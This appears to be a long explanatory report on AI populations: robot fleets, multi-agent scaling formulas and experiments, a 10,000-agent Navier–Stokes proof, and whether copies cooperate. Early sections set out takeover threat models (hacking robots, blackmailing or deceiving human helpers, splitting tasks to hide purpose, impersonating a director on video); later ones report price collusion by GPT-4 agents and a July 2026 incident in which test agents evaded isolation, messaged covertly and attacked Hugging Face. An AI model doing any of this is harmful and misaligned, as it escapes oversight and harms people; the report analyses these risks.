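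The radio network limits how many robots can send video from one place. If each robot sends 5 megabits a second and the local network can receive 100 megabits a second, it can serve 20 robots. A robot that interprets the images itself and sends only a short status report, at perhaps 1 kilobit a second, uses one five-thousandth as much capacity. On-board processing makes large fleets easier to connect, but the central planner receives less information about each robot's surroundings.

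### Taking over machines or working through people

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build it a body, because it could take control of existing robots by hacking or by deceiving the people responsible for them. Companies might also choose to put it in charge of their fleets. It could also pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to act for it, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison.

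Software may hold today's robots back more than hardware does. Figure's results partly support this, since better training raised success from 9% to 56% on the same kind of robot. A more capable AI could probably get a lot more out of existing robots. But many of the 5 million industrial robots weld or lift at a fixed station, and software can't make them mobile. They also come from different makers and often run on separate factory networks. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that most robots still follow programmed routines or human remote control, and that moving a skill from one body to another is very difficult.

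Cars, warehouse vehicles, drones and humanoids would be more useful to an attacker because they can move. Five companies accounted for 85% of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Vedomosti, so one malicious software update could reach a large share of humanoids. But a stolen fleet would still need electricity and repairs. Its owners could lock the chargers or cut the power, and most of the robots would stop within hours unless the AI also controlled the charging sites or had people to defend them.

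People are more numerous and more versatile than robots, and they look after themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares give two early examples of language models gathering people. One group of models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. They also mention that users protested when OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, a model that had flattered them. These cases show that text can get people to act physically, but going to a free parade takes little effort, and few of the people who came would have helped with something dangerous or plainly criminal.

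An AI could hide its purpose by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the work. One person might rent a building, another receive equipment, and a third install it. This would suit a plan that needed only a few people. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If so, the small number of robots in the world would offer no protection.

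Plans that need more helpers are harder to keep secret. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that at least one of *n* helpers does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 2% for two helpers, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. An AI could instead operate openly as a legitimate employer with a large payroll, but it would then depend on banks, courts and its workers' willingness to continue. Human helpers could therefore make up for a shortage of robot bodies much more plausibly in small or apparently innocent projects than in running a country against its people's wishes.

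### Virtual bodies

A virtual avatar, such as a face on a video call or a character in a game, needs only computation, not a factory or repair crew. An AI can create one in seconds and delete it when the conversation ends. Batching makes it efficient to run the language model behind many avatars, though generating the moving images takes extra computation. If the connection fails, the picture freezes, but nobody gets hurt.

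Developers already run far more virtual bodies at once than any humanoid fleet contains. Figure trained the balance network for Helix 02 in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, over five times the number of humanoids that makers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. The method works so well partly because simulated robots can fall repeatedly without being damaged.

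An avatar can appear in thousands of meetings at once, each time with a face and voice suited to the person on the other side. It can't carry a box or open a door, but for an AI that works through people, it may be more useful than a fleet of robots. For example, a warehouse manager who would never let an unfamiliar humanoid robot into the building might unlock the door after a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the regional director.

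## Whether more copies solve harder problems

An AI that appears in a thousand video calls at once can do a thousand times as much talking, but none of its instances gets better at solving a difficult problem. To solve harder problems, the copies would have to divide the work, make many attempts and keep the best, or pool their judgements. Each method has diminishing returns, and a simple formula for each shows how quickly they set in.

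### What the formulas predict

**Amdahl's law**, which came up earlier with the twelve-year drug project, puts a figure on the time that a team can save by dividing work. If N agents can share a fraction p of a job but have to do the rest in sequence, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

When 95% of the work is divisible, 10 agents finish 6.9 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents finish 19.6 times as fast. Adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 20 times, because the sequential 5% still takes as long as before. Finding a way to divide more of the job would help much more than adding agents. If 99% were divisible, the limit would rise to 100 times. Amdahl's law assumes that the agents lose no time to communication, so real teams should do worse.

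**Best-of-N** means making N independent attempts and keeping the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected result is:

expected best = mean + standard deviation × a(N), where a(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the bell curve, Φ(z) is the chance that one attempt scores below z, and the integral covers all values of z. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study groups of AI agents. The formula gives about 2.5 for 100 attempts and 3.9 for 10,000. A common shortcut, √(2 ln N), shows how slowly the benefit grows, but overestimates these values at 3.0 and 4.3. If attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 should score about 75. Another 9,900 attempts would add only about 13 points.

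The returns can be much better when an attempt either succeeds or fails. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem, 1,000 copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 5,000 copies have a 99% chance. Many copies could therefore solve a problem that a single copy almost always fails. But if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces, no number of attempts will help. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

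The earlier example in which a million copies were worth only two independent judges came from the formula for **correlated errors**. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, averaging the answers of N copies is as accurate as averaging this many independent answers:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Averaging the copies' answers cancels the errors that differ between copies but leaves the errors they share. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 copies count as about nine independent judges, and a million count as just under ten.

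| Copies | Speed-up when 95% of the work is divisible | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Effective number of judges, with a correlation of 0.1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | just under 20 | 3.9 | just under 10 |

Correlation between attempts does much less harm when a reliable test can pick out the best one. The best of 100 independent attempts is expected to score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and this falls only to 2.4 if the scores have a correlation of 0.1. Similar copies are therefore more useful for finding a proof that a computer can check than for voting on a question that nobody can check.

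None of these formulas allows for copies that improve each other's work. One copy might find a trick that helps all the others make better attempts. Experiments with teams of agents show that this happens, though mostly in small teams.

### Programming teams of up to five

The sequential limit appears even in very small teams. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested one to five copies of a model on three kinds of programming project: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and code that draws a picture. Each project had twenty parts and came in three versions. The most divisible version had eighteen independent parts, the mixed version had ten independent parts and a chain of ten, and the most sequential version had sixteen parts that depended on each other.

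The researchers assigned each agent its part in advance, so the agents did not have to divide the work themselves. The researchers ran each combination five times, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Under Amdahl's law, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the most divisible version, 1.7 times on the mixed one and 1.2 times on the most sequential one.

The measured speed-ups followed the same order. Teams gained almost nothing on the most sequential projects and typically worked about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent on the most divisible ones. That speed-up was significantly below the limit for teams of their size. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's teams came close to the limit.

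This experiment measured how much time a team could save, not whether it could do better work than one agent. Earlier results on that question were mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that coordination helps a lot on some tasks and hurts a lot on others. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that a team may settle on a compromise worse than what its best member would have produced alone.

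### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues then directly compared running 100 agents separately, as one team, and as several small teams. They used twelve tasks that a program could score automatically, including speeding up code for graphics chips, writing a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Every agent was an instance of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours to improve its solution. Team members had separate contexts but could all read and write notes on a forum. They had no manager or assigned roles, and the team's score was that of its best solution.

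The gains from adding separate agents soon levelled off. The first 50 agents produced 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 produced. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average.

| Task | Average for one agent | Average for one team of ten | Best of ten teams, compared with best of 100 agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
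| Checkable mathematical proof (0 to 100) | 3.5 | 23.2 | 188% higher |
| Classifying items in a network (0 to 100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | 17% higher |
| Browser exploit (0 to 16) | 3.75 | 5.40 | 17% higher |
| Choosing which data to learn from (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2% lower |
| Speeding up a language model's output (1 ÷ time taken) | 0.72 | 1.33 | 8% lower |

The best-of-N formula explains why small teams usually won. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. Ten teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so their expected best is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. Working together raised the average by more than the researchers lost by having fewer attempts to choose from. The formula correctly predicted the winning method on nine of the twelve tasks. It was less accurate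 where many attempts failed completely or reached the highest possible score.

On the four tasks where the researchers compared them, ten teams of ten agents scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100. On two of the four, the large team scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Its score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

The forum posts suggest a reason. Agents labelled their experiments with tags such as "WIN" and "FAIL", and quickly copied whatever seemed to work. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents were also more than three times as likely to agree with a named teammate as to disagree. Copying spreads a good idea quickly through a team of ten, but in a team of 100 it can lead everyone to abandon approaches that might have worked better. Research on human groups has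 found the same trade-off.

However, the result doesn't prove that a team of 100 has to fail. The researchers ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and the forum's index showed members of the biggest teams only the newest and unread posts. Better-organised notes might have let them use more of what their colleagues had learned.

Adding a manager made teams of ten perform worse. One agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the other nine did not communicate with each other. These teams scored below both the leaderless teams and the separate agents on all three tasks. On one task, finding the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager, and the manager had to relay any discovery before the others could use it.

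### Copies trained to work as a company

Wang and colleagues used a model they had not trained to work in teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one for teamwork. One instance acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all with the same weights. They share files and a message board, and any of them can read a colleague's full record of work. During training, every instance received the same reward, based on the whole team's result, and a time limit gave them a reason to work in parallel.

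On difficult proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with up to eight hires. But a team of nine also writes far more text than one agent, so the researchers tested two alternatives to find out how much of the gain came from teamwork. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the full team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and another instance of the model chose one of their answers.

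| Test | One agent | Up to two hires | Up to four hires | Up to eight hires | One agent, thinking longer | Eight separate agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional office tasks | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Finding obscure facts | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
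| Tasks in a computer terminal | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

A single agent that thought longer scored nearly as high on the proofs as the full team. Across the eleven tests where the team beat the ordinary single agent, longer thinking recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. Eight separate agents scored less than a point below the team on average across fourteen tests. Most of the team's advantage in these tests therefore came from using more computation rather than from working together.

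Teamwork did save time. The single agent that thought longer took about three times as long as the team, and on the proofs it needed 132 minutes per problem instead of 48. The separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, because the slowest one had to finish and then their work had to be compared. The researchers calculated these times by assuming that every instance reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, so the figures leave out delays from busy hardware. Finishing in a third of the time might matter a great deal under a deadline, even if one copy could eventually have done the job just as well.

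More hires often made the results worse. The proof score was highest with a limit of four hires, and the software repair score was highest with a limit of two. With a limit of eight, the team did worse than a single agent on both programming tests in the table. Only the office tasks, which are easier to divide, improved steadily. Separate agents were best at finding obscure facts, probably because one of the eight often found the right answer and the instance that read their work could recognise it.

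Teams also need time to get organised. In a fixed-time research test modelled on one in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the team did worse than a single agent when it had only three minutes, but better when it had five, ten or twenty. On research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, the small teams overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes of calculated time, but their final lead was about one point.

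Training made a large difference to whether teams helped. Zarov and colleagues found that their model with up to eight hires beat its own single-agent score on 12 of 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. Two models that had not trained in this system, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16. This may partly reflect unfamiliar tools rather than an inability to cooperate.

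Managed teams did well here but very badly in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. This may be because Avalon's specialists could talk to each other, so their discoveries didn't have to pass through the chief executive. As training continued, the chief executive hired more "lead" engineers, who rose from about 1% to 11% of hires in software projects. These leads mostly built things, spending only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Their colleagues followed progress by reading the leads' work.

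### Ten thousand agents on a mathematical problem

Even the largest of these teams was tiny compared with the populations Karnofsky and Amodei describe. In the best-known attempt to use thousands of agents on one hard problem, OpenAI set them to work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026.

These equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid could not do this, so it would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid correctly. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a "blow-up" can occur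 when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions of the problem the institute accepts.

The work went through several stages:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
2. It gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up.
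3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They found a blow-up there.
4. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched to a version of the model that had received more training.
5. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.
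6. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. While solving Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Split equally among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. At that rate, the agents would have spent most of their time working separately.

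Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

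This is the most impressive result so far from a large population of agents, but it doesn't show that the population had to be large. OpenAI did not report trying a single agent, or a team of ten, on the problem with the same model and hints. Nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem, so a few hundred might have been enough for Navier–Stokes, but 1,000 might also have failed. The new model, the Euler solution and the researchers' guidance could each have mattered more than the number of agents.

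At the pace of one agent in the group, a single agent would take about 100 years to write the group's 130 billion tokens. But it might need far fewer, since much of the group's work probably consisted of repeated ideas and dead ends. Finding out how much would require a comparison. A fair one would give 1, 100 and 10,000 agents the same problems, hints and total number of tokens, and would include several problems in case one group got lucky.

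The way OpenAI organised the work may have been as important as its scale. Separate groups could explore different approaches without copying each other, and exchanged ideas only after some time. This may have prevented the early agreement that seems to have held back the teams of 100 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. People made at least some of these decisions, including when to move agents to Navier–Stokes and when to share ideas between groups, so the run doesn't show that the 10,000 agents could have organised themselves.

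### Who deserves the credit

The 10,000 agents also built on years of human work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University and Diego Córdoba, his former doctoral adviser, had developed a way to construct a blow-up by combining an infinite series of solutions, none of which blows up alone. By 2023 they had used it to prove blow-up for a version of the Euler equations. Their method still required an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize rules don't allow. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work, and that the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

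A more bitter dispute concerns Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released their solution to a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. In a statement, he alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. Willison quotes his complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on the pair's work in Codex.

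OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and says that no one accessed specific user data. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means. According to Scientific American, however, OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's.

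The dispute also makes it harder to tell how much the number of agents mattered. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem helps, because it suggests that current methods can solve it. If the model had also learned something from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, even less of the result would be due to the 10,000 agents. The two of them had made substantial progress themselves using AI tools.

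### How far others have checked the proof

Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the one before, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the problem they wanted to solve. If they want to rely on a written version of the proof, they also have to check that it matches the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's formal and written versions do not match.

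In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, where a derivative measures how quickly something changes. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the two versions establish different bounds by different arguments. To show how this can happen with a much simpler example, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a faulty proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. It produced a correct proof, so the translation passed the check even though the original proof was wrong.

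Bastounis and colleagues argue that mathematicians should review OpenAI's written proof as they would any other paper, because the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), which reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

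The Clay Mathematics Institute has stricter requirements. It will consider a solution for the prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, remained published for at least two years and won general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Within about a week, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the team's Lean code represents the real problem. It also reported that the pair had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

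Checking results is a bottleneck for a large population of agents. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days to find their proof, but mathematicians were still trying to follow it almost two months later. Lean shortens this delay because a computer can check millions of lines. It helps less when people need to understand an argument well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

### Which problems suit many copies

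Mathematics is a nearly ideal subject for a large group of agents because they can try many approaches at once, a wrong attempt wastes little more than computing time, and a single success is enough. Searching for security flaws and making code run faster have the same advantages. It also helps if the model succeeds only occasionally, as in the proof task given to Qwen, where separate agents averaged 3.5 points out of 100 and small teams made the largest gains.

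Some problems also remain unsolved because they need a lot of skilled work in a known direction. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of another Millennium problem, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, many skilled copies of an AI could replace decades of work on problems like this.

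Witten is much less optimistic about the other part of the problem, the mass of particles in the theory. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off" because he sees nothing comparable to Balaban's work to build on. A large group of copies might discover a new direction by trying thousands of ideas, but it could also spend all its effort on variations of the same few. Choosing a good direction can save a lot of searching. On 20 November, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He said he had steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood, after which Claude supplied key steps.

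Copies help least when their work is tightly connected or when nobody can tell which answer is best. In a large program, for example, a change to one part can break several others. If a thousand copies each wrote a foreign policy strategy, no scoring program could identify the best one, and a vote among the copies would repeat the mistakes they share. More analysis did not lead to better decisions in a simulated betting task, where Avalon's single agent lost about 4% of its money and the team with up to eight hires lost about 23%.

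Many large projects contain both kinds of work. An AI company might use thousands of copies to test ideas for a better model, but each promising idea would then need a long training run. A military planner could study thousands of possible routes at once but would still have to guess how the enemy would respond.

### Whether stronger models would change the results

Better models seem to gain less from extra copies on any fixed task. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, teams added little on tasks that were already easy for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that is stronger still, scored well, but its results varied little between attempts, so extra runs helped little. At equal cost, teams of the much smaller Qwen model beat five separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. Running many copies of a weak model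 can therefore sometimes make up for its lack of skill.

Extra copies could still be useful as models improve, because people will give stronger models harder tasks, on which success is again rare and uneven. DeepSeek's teams still made clear gains on tasks that were difficult for the model. A model that can work reliably for days could also take on large projects that today's agents would abandon or spoil, and such projects often have more parts to divide among copies.

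Teamwork is likely to improve. Zarov and colleagues trained a fairly modest model for only 200 steps, yet it learned to benefit from a system in which two comparable models did worse than they did alone. With better training, teams might grow to hundreds or thousands of agents, rather than a handful, before becoming too large. OpenAI's run suggests that teams of that size can already do useful work in at least one field.

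Amdahl's law would still apply to a stronger model, but a clever enough agent might find a new way to divide a problem, as mathematicians do when they break a proof into lemmas that different people can prove. Faster thinking would also shorten any sequential steps that don't have to wait for the outside world. Correlated errors may be harder to remove, because copies of a stronger model would still share any mistakes left by its training. The developer could reduce this problem by using several different models, but then the agents would no longer all be copies of one model.

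The experiments provide very little evidence about what a million copies could do. The largest controlled comparisons used 100 agents, and the run with 10,000 had no comparison. If the pattern in these results continues, a million copies would achieve the most as thousands of small groups that work on different approaches or problems and occasionally exchange their best findings. They would resemble the world's scientific community more than one enormous mind. They could still be very powerful because, unlike human scientists, they could work around the clock and new copies wouldn't need decades of training.

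## Whether copies would negotiate and act together

A million copies divided into small groups would gain little from each other if the groups hid their findings or pursued conflicting goals. Identical weights don't prevent this, so copies with separate contexts and tasks may need to negotiate much as people do.

### Pooling, dividing and bargaining

Suppose a city uses one copy of a model to direct ambulances and another to schedule roadworks. The roadworks copy plans to close a street that ambulances use at night, because its context includes nothing about the ambulances. The copies can solve this by **pooling information**, which takes one message from the ambulance copy. If both copies need a new traffic map, they can save effort by **dividing the work**. Almost any rule for choosing which copy draws the map will do, because neither cares which one does it.

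**Bargaining** starts when the copies have the same information but different goals. Closing the street for a week would finish the roadworks quickly but delay some ambulances. Working only at weekends would help the ambulances but take two months. If each copy is instructed to do its own job as well as possible, more information won't settle the disagreement. The city could instruct both copies to minimise the total harm to residents, or let an orchestrator decide. Either approach is harder when the copies work for different people, or when each copy's goal is to complete its own task rather than to get both done.

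In the earlier case of two copies that bargain for the buyer and the seller of a house, suppose the buyer would pay up to £500,000 and the seller would accept £460,000. A standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(500,000 − price) × (price − 460,000)

The answer is £480,000, halfway between the limits. Two copies that revealed their clients' limits could agree on it at once. But if the seller's copy claimed its client's minimum was £490,000, the same rule would give £495,000. The buyer's copy might suspect a bluff, since it could have thought of the same one, but it can't see the seller's instructions. Identical training helps copies understand each other, but they still have a reason to mislead.

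### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

The **prisoner's dilemma** is the standard model of this temptation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points one copy receives.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
| :- | :- | :- |
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other copy makes the same choice as this one with probability q, whichever choice this one makes. The expected points are:

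cooperating = 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

defecting = 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is worth 3q points on average and defecting 5 − 4q, where q is the chance that the copies make the same choice. Cooperating is therefore better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the copies match 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. If they match only half the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 points and defecting 3.

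The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended a version of this reasoning in 1983 and called it **superrationality**. He argued that perfectly rational players in the same position will all reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. He tried the idea on twenty friends, using these payoffs. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and received 43 points each, while the six who cooperated received 15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have received 57.

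Under **causal decision theory**, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, this argument fails because the copies decide separately and one copy's choice can't change the other's. If the other copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, which is always higher. On this view, cooperating in the hope that the other copy will too is like avoiding doctors because people who see doctors are often ill.

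The objection is weakest for exact duplicates. If two copies have the same weights, the same context and no randomness, they must produce the same output, so one cannot defect unless the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares drew on cases like this for their **functional decision theory** (2017), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every instance of the same computation.

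Real copies are rarely exact duplicates, because they read different documents and chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random. A high rate of agreement can also mislead. If two copies each independently defect 90% of the time, they will match 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But a copy that decided to cooperate would have only a 10% chance of meeting another cooperator, so it could expect 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for defecting. The argument works only if one copy's decision to cooperate makes the other's cooperation more likely than the average record suggests, and checking that the weights are the same isn't enough to establish that.

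### Programs that can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way for players to cooperate without relying on superrationality. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that plays on its behalf and can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This argument also works under causal decision theory, because changing one program causes the other to act differently.

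The method is fragile because a program with one extra space no longer counts as identical. Language models can write more flexible programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models play games by submitting code that their opponents could read. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, and others were deceptive.

For a language model itself, the equivalent of the program is the weights, the context, the random choices and the surrounding software. A provider could certify that two instances have the same weights, but the copies that represent the buyer and the seller would both pass that test. Reading the weights wouldn't help much either, because nobody can yet reliably predict from billions of numbers what an instance will do in a negotiation.

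Copies could learn more about each other by exchanging contexts. Each could read the other's instructions, or even run a fresh instance on them to see how it would respond. But clients may want their instructions kept private, and a dishonest copy could send a false context. Copies could instead rely on what helps strangers cooperate, such as reputation, contracts and penalties. If copies can inspect each other's plans well enough to trust each other, human overseers with the same access can also check for plans they don't want.

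### How models treat copies of themselves

Experiments give little evidence that language models automatically cooperate with their copies. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play simple two-player games over ten rounds. One game rewards players for choosing the same option, but each player prefers a different one, so a fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 was poor at this and tended to keep choosing the option it preferred. It did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing.

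Telling a model that the other player is a copy of itself can make it cooperate more under some instructions and less under others. Long and Teplica found this in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) using a **public goods game**, in which each player can keep its points or put them into a pot that benefits everyone. They compared how much models contributed when told they were playing themselves with how much they contributed when told they were playing another AI.

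A copy may not recognize another copy unless someone tells it. Bai and colleagues tested ten models in *Know Thyself?* (2025), and only four ever identified themselves as the author of a text. Their accuracy was rarely better than chance.

Models can still act against other people's interests without recognising each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers. Without being told to collude, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Customers lost out even though the agents had no common goal and each was trying to earn money for its own seller.

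Zarov and colleagues ran larger games with Avalon-M1, the model they had trained to work in teams. They tested versions from different points in its 200 training steps, and all the players in a game usually had the same weights. In a public goods game without punishment, the average contribution rose from 49% of each player's points at step 50 to 81% at step 100, then fell back to 51% at step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

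Their clearest trend came from a stag hunt. Eight agents each chose between hunting a stag, which paid off only if at least six chose it, and hunting a hare, which guaranteed four tokens. Everyone would do best if all eight hunted the stag. During training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Superrational copies would all have chosen it, because each would expect the others to reach the same conclusion. But in one round, four agents chose the stag and four the hare, so two agents picked at random had only a 43% chance of having made the same choice.

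As training went on, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens more often in their reasoning, but not self-interest, so they did not seem to become more selfish. After one failed hunt, an agent expected the others to be cautious too, so it chose the hare. Similarity can spread distrust as well as trust, because a cautious copy has good reason to think the other copies are also cautious.

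Another game shows how copies can fail even when they agree on what has to happen. Eight crew members had too little air, and two had to leave for the others to survive. In 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, but most of those chosen waited for the group to confirm the decision while the group left it to them, and the air ran out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents worked together without being asked. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

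The most detailed account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

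OpenAI's technical report records that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

The attackers were copies of two models. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were running with reduced safeguards for the test.

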